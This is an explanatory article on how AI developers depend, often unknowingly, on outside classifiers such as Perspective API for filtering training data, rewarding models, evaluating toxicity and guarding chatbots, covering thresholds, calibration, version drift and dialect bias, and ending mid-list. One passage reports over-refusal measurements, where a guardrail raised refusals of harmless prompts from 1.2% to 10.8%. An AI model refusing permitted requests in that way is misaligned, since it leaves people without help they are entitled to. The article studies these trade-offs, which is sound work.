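# Hidden dependence on outside classifiers in AI safety filtering and training

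## Classifiers, scores and thresholds in a language model pipeline

A classifier is a model or rule that assigns an input to a category, such as spam or not spam, German or English, toxic or harmless. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, use classifiers at nearly every stage of their work. Classifiers help them remove harmful pages from training text, reward good answers during training and block dangerous requests to the finished product. Many of these classifiers belong to another company, a university or a volunteer project, which can retrain them, restrict access to them or shut them down. A team that relies on such a classifier may not notice the change, and some teams do not know that they rely on one.

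The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help news sites and forums deal with abusive comments, and language model developers later adopted it for their own purposes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

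### What Perspective returns

A program sends Perspective a short text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective can also score text for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language, and it covers 18 languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day.

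Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, traced how Jigsaw built the toxicity model. Paid crowd workers read comments without the surrounding conversation and rated each on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated every comment. Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label, then trained a neural network to predict the label from the comment's words. A new comment therefore scores high when it resembles comments that people had called toxic, as Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, also explained. The score estimates how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic, not how severe it is, so a comment scoring 0.9 may be no nastier than one scoring 0.6.

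### From a score to a decision

To act on a score, the user picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for a commenting system that news sites use, gives an example with Perspective, where the default threshold is 0.8. If a comment scores above the threshold, the commenter sees a warning and can rewrite it. If the new version still scores above the threshold, the system holds it in a queue for a human moderator.

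A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many items a classifier flags. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, ran Perspective over tweets aimed at candidates in the 2017 British election. Of about 3,700 tweets sent to one candidate, Ivan Lewis, Perspective labelled two as toxic at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7. It is also easy to set thresholds the wrong way round. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that replaces a model's answer with a refusal when the estimated probability of harm reaches a threshold. That threshold is 0.5 in the "mild" mode and 0.8 in the "strict" mode, so the strict mode blocks fewer answers.

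Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. Jigsaw has shown slides with an example of a false positive, where a naively trained toxicity model gave 0.82 to the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." People attack some groups so often online that the model learned to associate the groups' names with abuse, and Jigsaw added harmless text from Wikipedia to correct this. As an example of a false negative, Hartmann and colleagues cite a test where an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 on Perspective and the same insult in English scored 0.97, so no sensible threshold would catch both.

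A classifier can also make more errors in one language than in another. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score German tweets about Covid vaccines and English translations of the same tweets. At a fixed threshold, a moderator would have removed about four times as many tweets in German as in translation. The fault probably lies in how Perspective handles German, rather than in the translator softening the wording, because Italian tweets that went through the same translator kept almost the same scores.

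The harm from an error depends on how the flag is used. A false positive delays a comment on a news site, blocks the answer to a reasonable question in a chatbot, and excludes text from a model's training data. A false negative can leave a user with instructions for something dangerous. Lowering the threshold for flagging text produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured both error rates with and without a classifier named Jev in front of a small language model. Adding Jev cut the share of 720 harmful prompts that the model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised refusals of 250 harmless prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. A setup that also reviewed the model's output in selected cases refused fewer harmless prompts than Jev alone (4.0%) but answered more harmful ones (5.6%). The harmless prompts were written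 to look dangerous, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

### Why 0.5 is not an even chance

Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Hardly any forum has that proportion, so it is badly wrong to read a score of 0.5 on a real forum as a fifty-fifty chance that the comment is toxic.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the scores were perfect probabilities on the evenly split data, and that toxic and harmless comments on the forum score as they do there. Write *s* for the score, *b* for the share of toxic comments on the forum and *p* for the real probability that a comment with that score is toxic. Bayes' rule then gives

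p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [b / (1 − b)]

At a score of 0.5, the first bracket equals 1, so *p* equals *b*. If one comment in fifty is toxic, a comment that scores 0.5 has a 2% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.8 has about a 7.5% chance.

Actual scores are less tidy than this, but the measured gap between score and probability is in the same direction. Vidgen and colleagues had five people label 1,000 of the election tweets, chosen evenly across the range of Perspective scores, and treated the majority view as the truth. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a roughly 0.2 probability that a tweet was toxic. That standard is itself uncertain, because the most lenient of the five found 12 toxic tweets and the strictest found 103. Labels also depend on who assigns them. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds that a participant rated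 a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+, with other factors held constant.

So a Perspective score is closer to a reading on a private scale that Jigsaw maintains than to a probability. Vidgen and colleagues understood the normalisation mainly as a way to keep 0.8 useful as a cut-off while Jigsaw updated the underlying models. Other providers use different scales. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the newer scores from the company's own classifier as closer to the probability that a text violates its policies. A threshold that works for one service has no particular meaning for the other.

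### Where classifiers act in the life of a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in billions or trillions of words of text, mostly from the web. Developers filter that text first. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) describe the steps for a small German and English model. For the German text, they started with 4.83 trillion words from the web and kept 0.94 trillion. Much of what they removed was duplicated, garbled or in the wrong language, but they also dropped every page whose address was on a public blocklist, and every text in which more than one word in 200 was on a public list of obscene words. They then had a general language model grade 1.4 million documents for educational quality from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and used it to score the rest. Documents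 that scored 2 or more went into pretraining. The blocklist, the word list and the grading model all came from outside the project.

A threshold can be a percentile rather than a fixed score. For *Apertus* (2025), an openly documented multilingual model, the developers trained their own toxicity classifiers and removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores. If a new version of such a classifier raised every score by the same amount, this filter would still remove the same documents, whereas a fixed cut-off could remove more. The drawback is that a percentile filter removes 5% of the documents whether few or many of them are toxic.

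After pretraining comes training with feedback. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations, and classifiers help to choose the examples. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the Apertus team compared several classifiers on samples that volunteers had labelled, picked one built on Qwen3-32B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran it over the complete dataset. Then comes reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grade is the reward signal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common form,

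R = α R_helpful + (1 − α) R_safety

where one scoring model supplies the helpfulness grade and another the safety grade, and the weight α is typically between 0.6 and 0.8. There is no threshold in this formula. With α at 0.7, a drop of 0.2 in the safety grade takes 0.06 off the reward, and a drop of 0.02 takes off 0.006. Even small shifts in the scoring model reach the model in training, where a filter with a cut-off would ignore most of them.

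Developers commonly evaluate a model's toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the model writes 25 continuations of each opening, Perspective scores them all, and the tester averages the results. Jigsaw's engineering manager, Lucy Vasserman, told Tech Brew in *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were among the companies that had used this test. An error in evaluation does not alter the model, but it can change which model a developer releases.

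Once people can use the model, a classifier can serve as a guardrail, a check on inputs or outputs that can block, reroute or flag them. OpenAI offers other developers a free moderation service for this purpose. It returns a score and a yes or no for each category of harm, plus one overall flag. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic decisions to block. A developer who acts on the overall flag alone relies on OpenAI's threshold as well as its classifier.

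### How outsiders supply classifiers

Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service are hosted endpoints. Users send text to an internet address and get scores back, while the model stays on the provider's machines. Only the provider can change the model, and it can do so at any time. Users can save old scores, but not the model that produced them. OpenAI says that it plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

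Other classifiers come as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Apertus team published its toxicity classifiers this way on Hugging Face, a public repository for models. The publisher can replace or delete the file there without affecting copies that users have saved, but a script that downloads the current file at every run will pick up any changes. Some downloadable classifiers need a written policy as well as the text to be classified. Hartmann and colleagues point to Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, and note that whoever writes the policy now decides what counts as harmful, and that people track versions of these prompts no better than they tracked versions of models.

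A blocklist is cruder, and many people would not think of it as a classifier. *FLUX* (2026) uses UT1, a list of web domains from Toulouse Capitole University, and rejects any page from a listed domain before checking its content. The maintainers can add or remove entries at any time, which changes the decisions for anyone who downloads a new copy. Users can easily save a copy, since the list is only a text file, but an old version that nobody saved is harder to recover. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) chose two of its three lists, one of them from Toulouse, partly because each had an archive of past versions.

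The last form is a general language model instructed to grade or label text, usually called a model judge. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) used Qwen3-32B as a binary classifier, with instructions to label a response 1 if it softened its content for safety reasons and 0 if it was merely polite. A judge's prompt and model can change separately. The user controls the prompt, and rewording one line can change labels even when the model stays the same. Whether the user also controls the model depends on where it runs. A user can download and keep Qwen3-32B, but a judge on a company's servers is a hosted endpoint like any other.

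Providers of hosted models often publish two kinds of model name. A snapshot refers to one fixed version, while an alias refers to a version that the provider may replace with another. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a snapshot, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and an alias, omni-moderation-latest. A snapshot is available only as long as the provider keeps it running. For example, OpenAI has announced that gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, a snapshot of one of its general models, will shut down on 1 April 2027.

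## What makes a dependence on a classifier hidden

A team depends on an outside classifier if its provider would change the output of the team's pipeline by changing or withdrawing the classifier. The dependence is hidden if the team would not know that this had happened.

A team may have no record of a classifier that came with a software library or a borrowed dataset. A team may also name the classifier it uses but not notice that it has changed. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of user messages in *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations. The paper compares this with 6.05% for an older collection, *WildChat* (2024), and concludes that ShareChat is less toxic. OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024, between the two papers, so some of the gap may come from the classifier rather than the conversations.

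Reliance on a vendor's classifier is ordinary, rather than hidden, when its users know that the classifier has changed and check the effect. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023), a study of Twitter replies, had scores from Jigsaw's Perspective classifier from an earlier study, but rescored the tweets because Jigsaw had released a new version. It then tested a series of thresholds against a sample that people had labelled and chose 0.6, where Perspective matched the human labels 95% of the time.

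Drift in the input data is a separate problem. When people invent a new slur, an unchanged classifier starts to miss abuse, whether or not the team owns it. A classifier can also be wrong from the start, without any change in it or its inputs. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a filter meant to pick out high-quality training text and found that it gave many clear, informative texts no chance of being high quality. The filter had apparently learned to treat the style of news articles as a sign of poor text. These problems can look the same from the outside. If a filter starts flagging less text, the classifier may have changed, or the text may be cleaner.

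### Unstable signals and undeclared consumers

The idea is older than today's chatbots. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described maintenance problems they had seen as engineers at Google. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later.

One of these problems is the unstable data dependency, where a system takes in a signal whose behaviour changes over time. The signal may come from a model that its owners retrain, or a different team may control it, and both are often true of an outside classifier. Sculley and colleagues point out that even improving the signal can harm the system that uses it. If the old scores were badly calibrated, the system has adapted to them, and an unannounced correction disrupts it.

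For example, suppose Jigsaw recalibrated Perspective's scores to equal the real probability of toxicity on a forum where one comment in fifty is toxic. By the formula given earlier, a comment would need an old score of about 0.995 to get a new score of 0.8, which is a common cut-off. The new scores would be more accurate, but a forum that kept its threshold at 0.8 would filter out almost nothing.

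Another problem is undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's predictions without its owner's knowledge. Predictions are often stored in files and logs, and engineers on a deadline use whatever signal is easiest to get. Inside one company, access controls can reveal these consumers. Jigsaw has no such control over scores that other people have published in datasets, so it cannot warn everyone who trains on them. Those users also see little of the provider's side. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that each party in an AI supply chain can generally see only the components it manages.

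Teams are also unlikely to come across these links by accident. Compilers can list the code that a program depends on, but Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools for data were far less common. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents such a tool for language models, called ModSleuth. It uses an AI agent to read the papers, code and documentation behind a model and record every model or dataset that shaped it, then does the same for each of those. In four well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains up to eight steps long, including some that the developers themselves hadn't known about. The count covers models and datasets of all kinds, so it does not measure how many outside classifiers could still change. It is also a lower bound, because ModSleuth finds only dependencies that somebody wrote down.

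### Old labels and saved copies

A team has an inherited dependence on an outside classifier when it uses a dataset, label set or model that someone else made with that classifier. The classifier's judgements then reach the team without the team ever contacting the outside service.

*ToxicChat* (2023), a dataset of messages that people sent to a chatbot, is an example. Few of the messages were toxic, so to save effort the researchers first ran Perspective and treated everything that scored below about 0.04 as harmless. People labelled the rest. According to LMSYS's 2023 announcement of the dataset, people labelled 5,634 of the 10,166 messages. The other 45% count as harmless only because Perspective gave them low scores.

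None of those labels would change if Jigsaw retrained Perspective. The dependence therefore fails the first question and is not hidden in the full sense, but whatever Perspective missed in 2023 still affects anyone who uses the dataset. The low threshold should make such misses rare, and the researchers focused their own evaluation on the messages that people had labelled. Someone who trains a classifier on the whole set, believing that people assigned every label, is protected only by the low threshold. Once Perspective closes, nobody can extend the dataset in the same way.

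Hanu's *Detoxify* documents a free, downloadable toxicity classifier trained on labelled data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw. A team with a saved copy is unaffected by the shutdown, but it is still using Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Detoxify is therefore a poor independent check on Perspective, because the two learned from similar labels and may agree even when both are wrong.

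Researchers need to name the exact classifier they used, even if they saved a copy. Hanu warns that the Detoxify models on Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify software library, so two teams that both report using Detoxify may have run different classifiers.

Some tests combine old scores with new ones. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the evaluation set described earlier, counts a sentence opening as toxic if Perspective originally scored it above 0.5, and those labels are fixed. But the version of Perspective running on the day of the test scores the continuations that a new language model writes. Toxicity rates from 2021 and 2025 can therefore come from different classifiers, even though both tests used the same openings.

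### From GPT-4 to Olmo 3

A quality filter may depend on an outside general language model that never runs in the team's own pipeline. Of two of the best-known filters, one depends on an open model and the other on a closed one.

The filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, is a small classifier that imitates a general model's grades, like the German filter from Gold and colleagues. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 pages. The developers trained the classifier on 410,000 of these grades, tested it on the other 50,000 and kept pages it scored at least 3 out of 5. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed pages and wrongly kept ones, was 82% on the test pages. The developers treated Llama's grades as correct, so this score measures agreement with Llama rather than with teachers. Llama's weights are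 downloadable, so anyone with a copy can repeat the grading. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used the same method for German with a newer Llama model.

The quality filter from *DataComp-LM* (2024), known as DCLM, leads back to a closed model:

1. GPT-4, which OpenAI controls, generated most of a collection of about a million training examples. The figure comes from the description of the OpenHermes 2.5 model, which FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, reproduces.
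2. In February 2024 the model's developer, Teknium, published the collection as a dataset called OpenHermes-2.5, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*.
3. The DCLM developers used text from OpenHermes-2.5 as examples of high quality, along with popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Random web pages served as examples of low quality. They trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents and kept the 10% of web documents with the highest scores.
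4. Other developers adopted the classifier or the recipe. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the DCLM classifier itself, next to one of its own. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers trained a new classifier on the same two sources plus two collections of chatbot conversations, one of them WildChat. They used it to score 9.7 billion web documents.

The DCLM developers had a good reason for their choice. In one set of tests, models trained on the filtered text scored 41.0 on the project's main benchmark, against 35.7 when the high-quality examples came from Wikipedia. But the choice also favours a style of writing. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the high-quality examples as mostly instructions, questions and answers rather than encyclopedia or book prose. The filter that undervalued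 news articles had been trained on the same two sources. Olmo 3 probably inherits some of this bias, since the chatbot conversations that its developers added are also questions and answers. The developers ranked documents separately within each of 24 topics, which should keep whole subjects from being underrepresented, but not styles of writing within them.

If OpenAI changed GPT-4 now, Olmo 3's filter would stay the same, because everything after the first step is a saved file. The dependence is inherited, and would become live again only if someone used an OpenAI model to produce new examples. Later documentation can easily omit the origin. The entry for FineWeb-Edu in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) attributes the selection to a "custom designed classifier" and does not mention Llama.

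### How Perspective became the default

Hartmann and colleagues measured how widely researchers came to rely on Perspective. They searched three databases of academic papers and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they obtained the full text of 397. The first author read the passages around each mention of Perspective and decided whether the paper used it, and for what. Of these papers, 229 qualified, and the team found 12 more by following citations, for a total of 241.

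| How the paper uses Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in social science | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

The survey's total number of papers is more reliable than its breakdown by type of use. A language model used to check the labels agreed with the first author on 97.2% of decisions about whether a paper belonged in the survey, but on only 80.3% of decisions about its use. The survey also gives little information about private use, since companies need not publish how they filter their data. It leaves out much of the inherited dependence because most of the 168 papers excluded after reading had used Jigsaw's public datasets without using Perspective for scoring.

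The same researchers offer several reasons for Perspective's popularity, based on its history rather than on interviews with users. It was free and easy to use, and it returned results in about a tenth of a second. It launched in 2017, after a surge in online abuse and in the year that Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Google's name, a collaboration with Wikimedia (the organisation behind Wikipedia) and adoption by the *New York Times* gave it credibility. Jigsaw also published more about how Perspective worked than most commercial providers did about their own tools.

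Researchers then kept using Perspective because major benchmarks relied on it, and they could not compare results from another classifier with earlier work. But Perspective gave users no public version number. When Hartmann and colleagues rescored 77 datasets in 2026 to preserve the results, the most they could record about the version was the time of each request. Many researchers therefore used Perspective for comparability without being able to tell whether two results came from the same model.

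### Why it is a safety problem

The argument that hidden dependence threatens safety has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer defines a safety property by a score, for example "no training document scores above 0.8 for toxicity".
2. Someone else controls which score a text receives.
3. The developer has no independent check on the scores.
4. The property that the developer cares about can therefore lapse without the developer seeing it.

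In an invented example, a developer uses an outside provider's classifier to filter a million documents, of which 20,000 are harmful. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones, leaving 2,000. The provider then retrains the classifier, and on the next million documents, with the same number of harmful ones, it catches only 60%, leaving 8,000. If the developer checks the filtered text with the same classifier, it finds nothing above the threshold either time, so the stated property still holds even though four times as many harmful documents have got through. The only clue is that the filter removed fewer documents, which could equally mean that the second batch was cleaner.

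Not every use of an outside classifier satisfies the premises. A filter for educational quality may make a model less capable, but it does not usually define a safety property. A provider cannot alter a classifier that the developer has saved. The lack of an independent check is the easiest premise to remove, since even a modest sample of human labels, like the one in the Twitter study, would reveal a drop from 90% to 60%. The premises also imply only that a lapse can go unseen. How often providers make changes large enough to matter is an empirical question.

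One could object that depending on an outside classifier is no different from depending on any other vendor. Companies run their products on other people's servers, databases and code, and few people regard this as a safety problem.

Dependence on a classifier is hidden partly because it is not recorded as well as dependence in ordinary software. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) examined 48 open-source projects used to build AI systems and counted 4,664 direct dependencies, which led to 11,508 packages in all. This count was possible because software packages declare what they need. AI systems also have what Cesarano and Monperrus call undeclared behavioural couplings, such as a prompt that works only with a particular output format, and no standard tool tracks these. A threshold that suits only one version of a classifier is a coupling of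 the same kind.

Failures are also harder to notice. When a payment service goes down, the programs that use it usually report an error. A retrained classifier keeps returning valid numbers at the usual speed, so current monitoring, which Cesarano and Monperrus note focuses on delays and error rates, may miss the change. Developers may not be able to investigate further because, as *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out, they cannot probe a provider's model as they could their own.

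These are differences of degree, since other online services can also change without notice. The objection is, however, a sound argument against a rule that developers should use only classifiers they built themselves. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective detected hate speech poorly in real-world tests but still outperformed academic models, so a team that replaced it with its own classifier could easily have done worse.

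## Filtering training data with outside classifiers

An outside classifier's mistakes are hardest to undo in pretraining. A news site can restore a comment that Perspective wrongly flagged, but a language model is never trained on the pages that a filter removed beforehand.

### How a pretraining filter works

A typical filter has five steps:

1. The developer extracts plain text from web pages and splits it into units for scoring, such as documents or sentences.
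2. The classifier scores each unit.
3. The developer sets a threshold, sometimes a different one for each source. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, has a toxicity cut-off of 0.1 for web pages and court cases and no toxicity filter for scientific papers.
4. The developer drops whatever falls on the wrong side of the threshold, or keeps it with a tag. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a small classifier tags every document by topic, format, complexity and quality, and users select the documents they want.
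5. The developer trains the model on the remaining text.

How a developer splits the text can matter as much as the classifier. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of popular training datasets, scored text sentence by sentence and counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged any sentence. Under that rule, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 1,000 will flag almost 10% of harmless 100-sentence documents, if its errors are independent. Scoring whole documents can instead miss abuse. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. A developer who sent it whole pages would have let through any abuse after that point.

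A classifier's score can also determine how often a page appears in the training data. *Olmo 3* discarded the lowest-ranked web text and repeated the highest-ranked up to seven times. A page that the quality classifier overrates can therefore do more damage than one that is wrongly kept but not repeated.

Fixing a bad filter means filtering the data again and retraining the model, and pretraining took more than 90% of the computing for Olmo 3. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used quality classifiers to choose among machine-translated web pages. Its developers noticed only after training had started that the classifiers gave high scores to some uninformative pages, such as adverts and everyday conversations. A developer who keeps the unfiltered pages can repeat the filtering, but one who started from somebody else's filtered dataset has to find the missing pages first.

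### Word lists, blocklists and Jigsaw's comments

Before 2025, developers of open datasets often filtered with components that outsiders had made for other purposes. C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, left out every page containing a word from a public list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's autocompletion.

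*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes testing a blocklist of about 4.6 million web addresses, originally meant for universities, on 832 million pages. The list matched 0.73% of them. The developers then checked by hand every address that had matched more than 4,000 pages, and found blogging platforms and pop culture news sites among them. Fewer than 100 wrongly listed domains accounted for a significant share of everything the list blocked. The developers removed these domains from their copy, but the check is easy to skip, and a team that uses such a list unchanged gets the errors too. FineWeb's processing also begins with a blocklist of adult sites, as *GneissWeb* describes, and Gold and colleagues were still using one for their German data in 2026.

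Other teams trained their own toxicity classifiers, but on labeled comments that Jigsaw had published. *Dolma* (2024), an earlier dataset from the Allen Institute, has two such filters, one for hate and one for abuse with sexual or obscene content. Nvidia's *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes another, trained on 320,000 examples from two of Jigsaw's competitions.

The best-documented uses of Perspective as a pretraining filter are two experiments, reported in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). It is less clear how often developers used it for finished products. Tech Brew reported in 2023 that the companies Lucy Vasserman named as users of RealToxicityPrompts had also used Perspective to reduce harmful training data, but she does not say this about them in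 the interview itself. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* lists 17 well-known models of the time, only four of which had toxicity filters their developers had disclosed. The filters it describes for these models are word lists, Google's SafeSearch and a set of "safety discriminators", not Perspective.

### General language models as the source of labels

Like FineWeb-Edu's developers, many developers of open datasets in 2025 and 2026 filtered text with a small classifier that imitates a general language model's grades. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes this method for Portuguese. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, graded 700,000 documents for toxicity as well as educational quality. The same team had used 110,000 labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o for an earlier version of the dataset, so it has switched from a closed model to one it can keep a copy of.

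The toxicity filter for *Apertus* covers nine languages and relies mainly on labels from PleIAs, a French company. PleIAs made the labels for historical documents, which differ from web text, because existing toxicity filters often worked poorly on them, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). The labels were generated by Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, using a prompt that PleIAs had tuned on a small set of human judgements (*Common Corpus*, 2025). The Apertus developers applied classifiers trained on these labels to modern web pages. They chose the final versions by accuracy on held-out examples from the same labelled data, which does not measure how well the classifiers work on web pages.

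*Olmo 3* lists no toxicity classifier among its steps for web pages. The developers removed spam and adult sites with a blocklist, then sorted pages by topic and quality. The topic classifier is based on one in *Organize the Web* (2025), which was trained on a million labels from a small Llama 3.1 model and 80,000 from a much larger one. For scientific PDFs, the developers used two of Google's Gemma 3 models to detect personal data, and rules based on the models' answers removed 4.9% of the documents.

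Some developers reveal less. The safety filtering section of *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated removal of sexual content and personal data but names no classifier, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether anyone other than the developer controls the filter.

Newer classifiers can still be very inaccurate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran another team's safety classifier, SafeLM, over part of Olmo 3's training data and rechecked 975 documents that received its highest rating, "severe". Only 2.7% deserved the rating, and 61% were benign. Typical false alarms included source code, chemical safety sheets and domain ownership records. Removing every document that SafeLM rated severe would have removed about 23 benign documents for each one that deserved the rating.

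### What toxicity filtering does to a model

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on versions of C4 filtered at different Perspective thresholds. They measured toxic output by giving the models provocative prompts and scoring the replies with Perspective. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise abusive text and to answer questions. The table shows the percentage change relative to a model trained on all the text.

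| Documents removed if they score above | Share of data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

A threshold of 0.7 looks like a good trade. At 0.3, the loss in recognising toxic text is more serious, and the score on the hardest test set fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Extra training on this task, which all the models had received, did not make up for what the filter had removed. On the Pile, another large text collection, the same threshold removed a similar share of the data but reduced toxic output by only 31%.

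Longpre and colleagues point out that question-answering performance may have fallen because the toxicity filter left less text for training. I doubt that this is the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed 27% of C4 raised performance by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter removed 24% and lowered it by 2.0%.

The same quality filter also increased toxic output by 7 to 11%, depending on the threshold. This is a reason to check a decision by Apertus's developers, who did not filter FineWeb-Edu for toxicity because an education filter had already selected its pages. The two filters are different, though. The one that Longpre and colleagues tested favours text that resembles Wikipedia and books, and books contain a lot of profanity and sex.

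Welbl and colleagues, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, filtered C4 much more strictly, using a threshold of 0.05 that left only 22% of the documents. They tested their 1.4-billion-parameter model on RealToxicityPrompts. For openings labelled as toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective fell from 87% to 41%. But the filtered model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On a test of guessing a passage's last word, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

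The two experiments also show that a threshold alone doesn't determine how much text a filter removes. Welbl and colleagues kept 85% of C4 at a threshold of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues kept only 61% at the more lenient 0.3. Much of the gap probably comes from C4's bad-word filter, which had already removed many toxic pages from the copy that Welbl and colleagues used but had not been applied to the copy that Longpre and colleagues used. Differences in how the teams split documents, or in the version of Perspective, could explain the rest.

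### Whose text disappears

Filters remove some kinds of English more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compared C4 with a copy that still contained the pages removed by the word list. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English. These figures depend on dialect labels from a model trained on tweets. If that model treats swear words as a sign of African American English, the figures overstate the gap.

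In a sample of 100,000 documents that the list removed, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered subjects such as medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity.

Hartmann and colleagues support a similar claim about Perspective by citing *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). Xu and colleagues took GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained, and made it less toxic in four ways: further training on harmless comments, two methods of steering its choice of words, and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. All four relied on Jigsaw's labelled comments. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English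 and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Xu and colleagues blame the labels, in which dialect and identity terms go together with toxicity more often than they should. A pretraining filter that learned from the same labels could easily have the same bias, but the experiment did not test one.

Welbl and colleagues found that filtering C4 with Perspective made their models worse at predicting every kind of text they tested. The loss was larger for tweets in African American English than for those in White-aligned English. It was also larger for sentences about actresses than for those about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well.

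Quality filters may now be a bigger problem than toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, includes a test of a small model trained on Dolma. How well the model predicted the slang correlated with scores from Dolma's quality filter, but not significantly with scores from its toxicity filters. This is only a correlation in one model, but most new datasets have a quality filter, including those without a toxicity filter.

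### When the filter also grades the model

Welbl and colleagues could have filtered C4 with a toxicity classifier of their own. They chose Perspective because it was the closest match to their automatic test, which also used Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues call this kind of arrangement circular evaluation. In its full form it has three steps:

1. A tool labels data as toxic or harmless, such as the openings in RealToxicityPrompts.
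2. A developer filters the training text with the same tool.
3. The developer grades the finished model with the same tool.

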